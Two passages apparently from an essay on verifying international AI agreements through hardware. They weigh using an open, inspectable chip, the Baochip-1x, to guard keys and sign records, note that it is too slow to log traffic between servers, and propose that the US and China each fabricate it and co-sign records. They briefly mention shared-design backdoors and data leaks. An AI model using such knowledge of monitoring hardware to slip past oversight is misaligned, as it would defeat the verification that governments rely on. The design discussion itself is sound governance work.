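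Such a chip is too slow to record the traffic between AI servers. The main processor of the Baochip-1x runs at 350 MHz. Even if it handled 32 bits in every cycle, it could process only about 11 gigabits per second, whereas a single link between servers can carry 400. The chip could still guard keys, sign hashes or compare two verdicts. Recording the traffic would require faster hardware, which is harder to inspect.

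Older nodes also make it easier for each state to produce its own chips. The United States and China both have factories that can make 28 nm chips. Each could manufacture its own version of a published design. The two states could then install their chips side by side and accept a record only if both chips sign it. Each state would need a golden reference only for the chip from its own factory. A backdoor in the shared design could still defeat both chips. Each state would also worry that the other's chip leaks data, so all the chips' output would have to pass through a channel that both states can monitor.
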